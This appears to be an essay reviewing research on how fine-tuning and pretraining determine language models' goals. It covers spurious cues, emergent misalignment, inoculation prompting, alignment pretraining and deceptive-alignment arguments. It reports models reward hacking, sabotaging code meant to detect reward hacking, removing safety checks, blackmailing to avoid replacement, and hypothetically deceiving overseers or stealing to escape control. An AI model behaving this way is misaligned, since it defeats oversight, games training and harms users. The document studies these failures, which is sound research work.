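In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model to answer factual questions with a web search and maths problems with a Python interpreter. They attached a cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer inside a pair of tags. When they later attached the same instruction to difficult maths problems, the share of attempts that used a web search rose from 1.7% to 23.4%. With a cue that looked like a label from a web index, the share rose from 0.9% to 40.1% on grade-school maths.

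They then varied how often the answer-tag cue accompanied a factual question rather than a maths problem. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searches on the difficult maths problems by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, it had no effect. This fits the part of the rule about discriminating examples, although the threshold is uncertain because they trained only one model per condition.

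A maths problem with the cue attached is less useful than it seems for distinguishing a model that follows the cue from one that searches only when needed, because a model that runs a pointless search, ignores the results and still gets the right answer earns the full reward. Yang and colleagues fixed this by having another model judge each use of a tool and deducting half a point for an unnecessary one. The training questions stayed the same, but the two policies now earned different rewards, and the effect of the cue fell almost to zero.

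A cue's effect also depends on its meaning. When the researchers added a line typical of Python code to the factual questions, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Cues added to maths problems never made the model use Python on factual questions, apparently because it made little progress on the maths during training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

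Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, found a similar effect of meaning in a model that rates image quality. They added to each prompt a line of text that matched the image's true quality about 90% of the time. In one version, the line described the image as coming from a good or bad source. In another, it was the letter A or B. After reinforcement learning, they showed the model the same image with each line in turn. Switching from the bad source to the good one raised the rating by 1.36 points on a five-point scale, while switching from B to A raised it by only 0.11. Repeating a neutral sentence eight times rather than once raised it by 0.59, so a cue could have a large effect without describing quality.

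Before this training, switching the description of the source moved the model's rating by 0.24 points. Training with shuffled lines, which had no relationship to quality, cut this effect to less than 0.01 points, while training with lines that were right 90% of the time raised it to almost six times its original size. The model's prior knowledge had made it favor this cue over the others. Examples where the cue and quality disagreed removed that preference when there were enough of them, but one in ten was too few.

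The hardest case for the hopeful argument is training in which no example separates the intended goal from the spurious cue. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) rewarded ten models with up to 14 billion parameters for answering multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though they would have received the same reward for simply choosing A.

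Those Qwen models did what the rule predicts for a target that is easy to extract. Llama 3.1 8B was also good at this kind of maths, but it adopted the cue anyway. The training schedule may explain part of this. In the first stage, the models had to answer with a letter alone, and in the second they had to answer before giving their reasoning. They could work out the problem first only in the last stage. Early on, A would have been much easier to produce than the correct answer for a model that needs to write out its working, and the model may have kept answering A after it could do better.

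Some models could still solve the problems but ignored their own solutions. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. Another language model graded its responses and found that the reasoning supported the right answer but the choice was wrong in about 66% of the test problems. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning, found this mismatch in 19%.

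The habit also spread beyond maths. Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it honestly. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of its answers when that was option A and in none when it was option B. It had learned to prefer option A, whereas in emergent misalignment, narrow training makes a model more harmful in general. After 200 further steps of training with shuffled answers, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. Examples that separate the cue from the target may therefore work less well after a model has adopted the cue than they would have from the start.

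A model that stops following a cue may still represent it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* reports that methods for making models rely less on cues such as shared words can make those cues easier to extract from the models' representations. If extractability does predict use, later training that rewards the same cue might quickly make the model rely on it again.

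Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, included a larger model, with 70 billion parameters. They compared three methods of fine-tuning Llama models on examples or preferences, with a cue or other distortion in 10% or 90% of the data. In one task, for instance, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Accuracy often fell at 90%, but in some tasks it held steady or rose. Larger models may have been more robust, but Shuieh and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They also measured accuracy rather than how far a model followed the cue, so their results are a weak test of the rule.

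The rule holds up in part. Adding discriminating examples reduced reliance on a cue in the tool and image experiments, and the models used some cues much more readily than others. But none of these newer experiments measured the description lengths of the target and the cue, so nobody knows whether relative extractability predicts their results as well as it did for BERT. The share of discriminating examples needed also varies too much between tasks for developers to rely on any one number.

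### From features of a text to goals

A dash or a verb ending is a property of the text that anyone can check. "What the designers intend" depends on the model's relation to particular people, so one company can want an answer that another forbids. The model also has to work out what the intention requires in each new situation, whereas a dash looks the same everywhere.

This makes it hard to measure how extractable the intended goal is, because a probe needs correct labels. If the people supplying them make the same mistakes as the raters, the probe will measure how easily the model can predict approval, much as the reporter in the diamond vault could learn to output what people would believe.

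The closest experiment to date had instruction-following as its target. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models, which judge which of two answers is better, and tested them on material very different from their training data. A 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to judge Python programs was 84% accurate at judging answers to questions about American history. The model seems to have relied on a general concept of following instructions.

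More careful tests suggested otherwise. Reward models often failed when a prompt offered "$100" or "a free personal trainer" for answering incorrectly. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour answers resembling those of a person in internet text, who would presumably want the reward. The models also typically gave higher scores to text they could predict more easily, which partly explains their success on unfamiliar subjects. Techniques that work with a model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest tests. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't separate instruction-following from a competing concept that the models had learned in pretraining.

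Experiments on features also don't show how a model would pursue a goal over many steps. The maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closer to showing this, since the agents that did badly at reaching the cheese tended to do well at reaching the corner.

The problem with prompts that contain only the target probably carries over too. Suppose an assistant earned rewards only when it did what its designers intended and a grader was watching. Training could punish it for pleasing the grader against the designers' wishes and still leave it with the rule "do what they intend while a grader is watching". Only examples without a grader would distinguish this rule from the intended goal, and training can't reward those.

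Scale alone needn't favour the intended goal. Suppose the target takes 200 bits to describe and the cue takes 100, so the ratio of cue to target is 0.5. If a larger model halves both, the ratio stays the same. If it cuts the target to 100 bits and the cue to 25, the target becomes easier to extract, but the ratio falls to 0.25 and training needs more examples that distinguish the two. Clymer and colleagues cite models trained on human preferences that, even at 175 billion parameters, often ranked wrong answers above right ones because the wrong answers were longer.

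## How narrow training activates broad concepts in language models

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data can change its behaviour far beyond the subject of that data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for Python code with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions selected to reveal the change, about 20% of its answers were harmful in these ways, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

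A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. They kept the code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Giving a student the flawed code they asked for is helpful, whereas hiding a flaw from a trusting user looks malicious or careless. The models seem to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant as well as from the code.

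### From code to bad advice

Training on bad advice has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 questions that might bring out misbehaviour, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models became misaligned when trained on wrong answers, but not when trained on correct answers to the same training questions. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

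Wang and colleagues got the same result with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in a single field. Rewards carry much less information than written examples, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

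The size of the effect varies widely. Turner and colleagues (as summarised by Wang and colleagues) got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, while Kaczér and colleagues measured about 4% after training on insecure code. Some of this variation comes from the measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual test depends on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. The test can also count a loss of ability as misalignment.

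### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and researchers can often interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pretraining.

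The researchers searched 2.1 million features and first picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad advice. They then added each of these to the activity of the original GPT-4o, a technique known as steering, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting the same features from the misaligned models made those models behave better.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Steering GPT-4o towards it produces answers in the style of a comically evil villain. The feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

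The steering result is good evidence that GPT-4o had the concept before the harmful fine-tuning, because strengthening it was enough to make the original model misbehave. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including bad ones. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening the model's imitation of a villain makes the training examples more probable, which improves its training score. The same change also makes the model behave badly in other situations.

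Other features among the ten respond to sarcasm, satire and understatement, and fine-tuning strengthened different ones depending on the data. Training on cartoonishly wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Domingues and colleagues likewise found, across eight models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. So "the evil concept" is too simple a description of what these models learned.

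### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained to write insecure code usually becomes a worse assistant in other respects too. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. To train a model to misbehave only in the field covered by its examples, they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour in other fields. The general solution, misbehaving across fields, fitted the training data better than the narrow one. It was also more stable, in that disturbing the model did less to undo what it had learned.

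*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests the same idea less directly. It varies the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, in 29 ways on one model and one dataset. None of these variations improved the model's behavior on other subjects without fitting the examples less well. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also cites the result from Soligo and colleagues, but cautions that studies in this area use varied data and training methods.

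One possible explanation is that the broad rule is simpler. "Give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and if every training example is about medicine, both rules fit the data equally well. A model that already has a concept of a bad adviser can therefore fit the data by making that concept more influential, while the narrow rule also requires it to learn to limit the bad advice to medicine.

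These findings support the second and third premises of the hopeful argument. Fine-tuning activated a broad concept that the model already had, which was easier than learning a narrow rule. If training also favours broad concepts when the examples show good behaviour, a modest number of suitable examples could activate a general concept of doing what the model's designers intend.

There is some evidence that narrow training can also reverse broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples removed almost all of the misalignment. The same amount of training on correct health advice left a misalignment rate of only 0.5%, although the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

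The other reading is that training activates whichever broad concept the data suggest, whether that is a villain or a good assistant. Emergent misalignment doesn't show that a model would learn the villain if both fitted the data equally well, because the examples contradicted the intended goal from the start. A good assistant would not secretly give users insecure code. The experiments do show that faulty data in one field can shift a model's behaviour in all the others.

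The share of faulty data needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code they saw it only when 75% was insecure. The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, a level at which their behavioural test detected no misalignment.

### Strange tastes and short answers

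Harmless data can produce the effect too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a copy trained on popular tastes did not. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Kaczér and colleagues measured a similar rate, 4%, with insecure code.

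Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects something malign in answers that express a fondness for bad recorder playing, although people would not infer malice from them. Alternatively, any odd behaviour may move the model away from its usual character as an assistant and towards other characters, some of them unpleasant. On either account the model uses a broad concept, but it may not be one that a person would see in the examples.

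*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in answer length between the datasets explained much of this rapid recovery. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make a model misaligned and realign it repeatedly. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. This counts against treating rapid realignment as proof that a good concept has returned, at least until someone repeats the experiments of Wang and colleagues with the same control. The steering results are harder to explain by length, because they involve no further training.

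### Telling the model that the behaviour was requested

If the stated purpose of a request can change what a model learns, developers can influence that learning by changing the request. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave out that instruction when they use the model. The security-class request in the experiment by Betley and colleagues works in much the same way.

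Tan and colleagues first tried inoculation with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When the training examples began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to write in capitals, though less reliably. It almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed.

They then trained models on examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. This greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one-sentence instruction had made the narrow solution easy to learn.

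The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. A model told to be evil would already be likely to write insecure code, so training on that code would do little to change its general character. The instruction's meaning matters a lot. A similarly worded instruction that described a model that writes code, but didn't mention errors, had no protective effect.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well for inoculation as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. This worked less well for Alice, a character who writes in capitals. Inoculation can evidently draw on what a model learned earlier, but not reliably.

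Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a spurious cue in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. This pattern was reversed in the test data. Training with an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance made the model rely on this cue much less afterwards, and the best version of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue.

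This is remarkable because no training example separated ambiance from sentiment. The instruction gave the model another explanation for the pattern, so the model didn't have to treat ambiance as part of what makes a review positive. A language model's understanding of instructions can therefore partly substitute for better data. That supports the hopeful argument, but the developers had to know the cue and name it. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food, worked much worse.

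Inoculation instructions can sometimes be vague and still work. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a particular string of characters appeared in the request. An instruction during training that mentioned "an unusual token", without identifying it, largely prevented the string from triggering misbehaviour later. But small changes in wording can weaken the effect. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was a useful inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

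An inoculated model can still misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts about writing code brought back broad misalignment, even though the prompts contained no instruction to misbehave and hadn't appeared in training. Models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes behaved similarly. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) recommends leaving the inoculation instruction off a small set of clean examples, so that the model is also trained on the desired behaviour without it. This reduced leakage, but users could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it.

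In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine misbehavior more firmly to one context. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that described a new word as marking a special mode where AIs may misbehave for research. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the word in the system prompt. When they removed the word, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the word in its prompts but not the documents. Broader misalignment was also lower, at 17% compared with 41%.

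The trained behavior still appeared without the special word when a prompt resembled those from training. The benefit did not reliably carry over to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall. Teaching a model a new concept for this purpose worked no better than using one it already had.

### Cheating in Anthropic's training environments

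The experiments with insecure code and bad advice used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in tasks the company had used in real training. They gave a pretrained model information on how to cheat on coding tasks, either in documents or in its prompt, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks they knew it could cheat on.

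The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to be better aligned than it was. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

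Inoculation also worked here. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were the same in both versions, so the model's general behaviour depended largely on whether the cheating broke a rule.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the effect. They tested an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of cheating. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the study's main test. But both were more likely to claim results that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The two studies used different models, training and tests, so it isn't clear why the Anthropic model became so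 much worse.

Inoculation protects a model's character from faulty rewards but does not fix the rewards. A model that cheats whenever it has permission is safer than one that has become generally hostile, but in training it has still practised getting the reward rather than doing the task.

### Pretraining on aligned AI

Inoculation is meant to keep a bad concept from dominating a model's behavior. Developers could instead try to make a good concept more prominent before fine-tuning begins. The internet contains a lot of writing about AIs that deceive or attack people, and a pretrained model may use it to predict how an AI assistant would behave.

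In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

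| Pretraining data | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most. The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each scenario in the first group, so a model could do well there by remembering what the AI did in similar documents. They wrote none for the other scenarios, yet the improvement was about as large.

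The difference also persisted after fine-tuning. Both models received the same further training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In the first group of scenarios, the model pretrained on documents about aligned AI then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

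These were small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it on maths, coding and similar problems. The documents still had the expected effect on the multiple-choice scenarios, though a smaller one. On tests where the model acted as an agent, documents about aligned AI made no significant difference on average.

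In conversation, documents about misaligned AI generally improved behaviour as much as documents about aligned AI, and on one test they improved it more. The OpenAI researchers suggest that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour from later training. If that is right, a concept's salience alone doesn't determine whether it improves or worsens the model's behaviour, and a model can learn to recognise treachery from a story about a treacherous AI without becoming treacherous itself.

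### Giving reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has tried to teach its models why they should behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI can achieve its goal or avoid being replaced by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%.

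They then had the assistant explain its values as it made the same kind of choice. Training on the best version of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%. This is plausibly because an assistant could pass up an unethical option for many reasons, including never having noticed it. Having the assistant explain its values rules out most of these reasons, much as an example designed to distinguish between them would.

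In the most efficient examples, which looked nothing like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests, and they also produced better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The final step in preparing the data was to rewrite each answer to follow the constitution in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

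So good behaviour doesn't spread as automatically as the experiments with insecure code might suggest. Training on thousands of correct choices had little effect on its own, even though training on thousands of insecure programs changed a model's whole character. This may be because insecure code is unusual for an assistant and gives the model a lot of evidence about who might have written it, whereas declining to blackmail somebody is ordinary.

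Before fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In their best experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the documents resembled the test. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks that target harmlessness, so it rewarded the same kind of behaviour that the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not be enough to stop a model learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

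In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone can spread good behaviour. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in fields the training had not covered. The gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. This is the closest counterpart to emergent misalignment for good behaviour, and it too depends on rewards that favour the intended behaviour.

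### When the examples disagree with the explanation

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training doesn't fully agree with the documents. They invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models were trained on documents about AIs that follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, which never mentions cost. Others were trained on documents about AIs that maximize profit. All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which either goal would lead to the same choice of crew.

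After training on these ambiguous examples, the models were tested on cases where the two goals called for different crews. A model with about 110 billion parameters that had been trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The model trained on documents about profit chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. This strongly supports the idea that prior knowledge can determine which goal a model learns when the training examples fit both, though each model had seen 190 million tokens about one goal and nothing comparable about the other.

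Then the researchers replaced 164 examples, 2% of the total, with ones that favoured the opposite goal. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximized profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The earlier calculation about mistaken ratings makes the size of the reversal less surprising. If a model assigns each example a one-in-fifty chance of being a mistake, three examples that fit profit but contradict the charter are enough to overturn odds of 100,000 to 1 in the charter's favor, and 164 would overturn any realistic initial odds. Profit was arguably the better explanation of the data, since it fit every example and the charter fit only 98%. But designers whose raters sometimes make mistakes would still want the model to stay with the charter.

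Explanations also helped less with rules that the examples didn't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on decisions that involved five of the charter's seven clauses. When the models had also read documents about all seven, compliance with the other two rose from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a second set of experiments, fine-tuning models on some rules of an invented version of the Python programming language made them follow the other rules less.

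The training method also mattered. Reading about the charter raised a third model's use of it by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning. In the second case, the model mostly chose profit. When Baines and colleagues let it reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have seen in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

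## Understanding an intention without adopting it

Baines and colleagues' model could still describe the charter, and endorsed it about as often as before, after 164 contrary examples had led it to choose crews mainly for profit. That fits the main reply to the hopeful argument, which is that a model can understand an intention without adopting it. The reply has premises of its own:

1. What a model knows about its designers' intentions is part of its world model.
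2. What the model pursues is a separate fact about it, so two models with the same knowledge can have different goals.
3. Training changes what a model pursues only through its behaviour, by making some actions more likely and others less.
4. A model with a rival goal can behave as its designers intend on every training example.

So a model can come out of training with a rival goal, however well it understands the intended one.

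People who give this reply usually accept the first premise of the hopeful argument, that the model already represents the intention. They dispute the third, that training tends to settle on goals that are easy to learn and already represented, because a model can use a concept to choose actions that score better without adopting it as a goal. If the model also uses its knowledge to behave well until training ends, the fourth premise fails too, because no training example penalises the model.

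Hubinger and colleagues give an example of why behaviour matters. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The reward arrives after the delay, so a system could work out that it comes from the lamp. But a system that wants the button pressed and one that wants the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can. The delay can therefore correct a system's beliefs about the reward without changing its goal.

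Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for information about the training objective to get into a model. Training can build it into the model's goal, or the model can learn it from its inputs like any other fact. Pretraining doesn't fit neatly into either category, because training itself puts the information into the model, but only to improve its predictions. They allow for this in a note, acknowledging that information introduced by training may still not be part of the goal.

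### Belief and motivation

The second premise of the reply resembles David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who knows that a shop sells umbrellas won't go there to buy one unless they also want something, such as to stay dry. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) compares a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if both say butter and the man has bought margarine, the detective made his mistake when he wrote his list, while the shopper made his when he picked up the margarine.

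A world model is like the detective's list, because a bad prediction in pretraining shows that something in it is wrong, and training corrects it. A goal is more like the shopper's list. An assistant that pursues restaurant bookings for their own sake isn't mistaken about anything, so learning more facts need not change what it pursues.

Some philosophers reject Hume's view and think that sincerely judging an act to be right already gives a person some motivation to do it. But "my designers want me to refuse this request" is a fact about other people's wishes, and people can easily know what others want without being motivated by it. A burglar, for example, knows that homeowners want him to stay out. The comparison with people is a good reason to think that a model could know what its designers want without adopting it as a goal, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a neural network,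 where the same numbers may encode both the knowledge and the goal.

### The deceptive model and the scheduler

Shah and colleagues assume that their intended model and their deceptive model are both very knowledgeable. The deceptive model knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. Even if the scoring is faultless, the two models behave the same way throughout training, while the deceptive one works out how to escape human oversight.

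Their scheduling assistant goes wrong without any such plan. It learned the goal of booking restaurants when that was what Alice wanted. During the pandemic, she asks it to arrange a video call with Bob, and it reminds her how much she has missed the curry at Thai Noodle. When she says she would rather not get sick, it tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she gives in.

The assistant understands Alice and uses what it knows about her tastes to talk her out of the call. If it had merely misunderstood her, it would have arranged the call as soon as she asked. In a third story from Shah and colleagues, which they call quite implausible as a forecast, an AI learns to write software changes that programmers approve by clicking "merge". Its goal is to get people to click "merge", and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful software. Once it has read enough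 on the internet to understand its own situation, it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click.

The scheduler and the deceptive model cause trouble for different reasons. A few training examples with video calls might have corrected the scheduler, but not the deceptive model, which would have arranged those calls too. Even for the scheduler, though, many conditions stay fixed throughout any training run. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries.

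None of these stories is evidence that training would produce such a model. Shah and colleagues stipulate that the scheduler knows what Alice prefers and has a goal that ignores it. Someone who accepts the hopeful argument would expect an assistant that already keeps track of her preferences to learn "book what she prefers". Shah and colleagues don't explain why it didn't.

### A clear concept can also serve a deceiver

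In the discussion that followed *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that a system is less likely to end up aimed at a rough approximation of human values if those values are a natural abstraction, a concept that many predictive systems learn correctly.

One reader replied that this only rules out goals that are close to the intended concept but slightly wrong. A deceptively aligned model also learns the concept correctly, but keeps it in its world model without adopting it as a goal. The reader thought Wentworth's point might even suggest that deception is more likely. A natural concept appears in the world model first, and giving the model a reason to pretend to share the goal is arguably one of the simplest ways for training to make it act on that concept.

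This is a good objection, but it assumes that the model has another goal that its knowledge serves. Wheaton's argument about the order of events is meant to show that the model will understand the designers' intention before it forms any lasting goal. Training can then direct the model toward that intention. But if a lasting rival goal forms first, the model can use the same understanding to hide that goal.

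Hubinger and colleagues describe the second case as a race. A deceptive model that has worked out only part of the training objective will make mistakes, and each mistake is a chance for training to correct its goal. The outcome depends on whether this happens before the model works out the rest of the objective. Training may also respond to a mistake by improving only the model's planning, so that it stops making detectable mistakes. After that, the model's goal has little effect on its behavior in training, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. A pretrained language model would start this race with much of the necessary knowledge.

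Wentworth has since narrowed his claim. He is fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other humans, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about human values themselves, which vary more between cultures than ideas of what counts as a tree. Another reader of *Alignment By Default* pointed out that a model can learn what people mean by "human values" from how they use the phrase, but the result would be a contradictory mess. This reader preferred concepts such as "I am trying to do what my programmer wants me to try to do", and thought that choosing the right concept and pointing a model at it still needed much more work.

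That concept is closer to the intended goal, and it refers to the model itself. A model can read thousands of accounts of employees trying to do what their managers want, and learn exactly what such an employee would do, without itself trying to do what its designers want.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

The argument over whether a machine that knows what people intend will also care about it is older than language models. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a story about a machine called the Outcome Pump that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre. They also want her alive and unhurt, but they didn't ask for that. The pump has a button for users to press if they regret the outcome, but it also makes it very unlikely that anyone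 will press it, and in the story a burning beam crushes the user before they can.

Rob Bensinger, who like Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that a really intelligent machine could know what the user meant and still not act on it. In his account, programmers write a goal into an early version of an AI before they fully understand human values. The AI later becomes intelligent enough to see what they wanted, but by then it is acting on the goal they wrote.

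*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains Yudkowsky's view in the same way. In its example, an AI with the goal of making humans happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The AI listens to their protests and understands that its programmers now think the goal was a mistake, but neither changes what it does.

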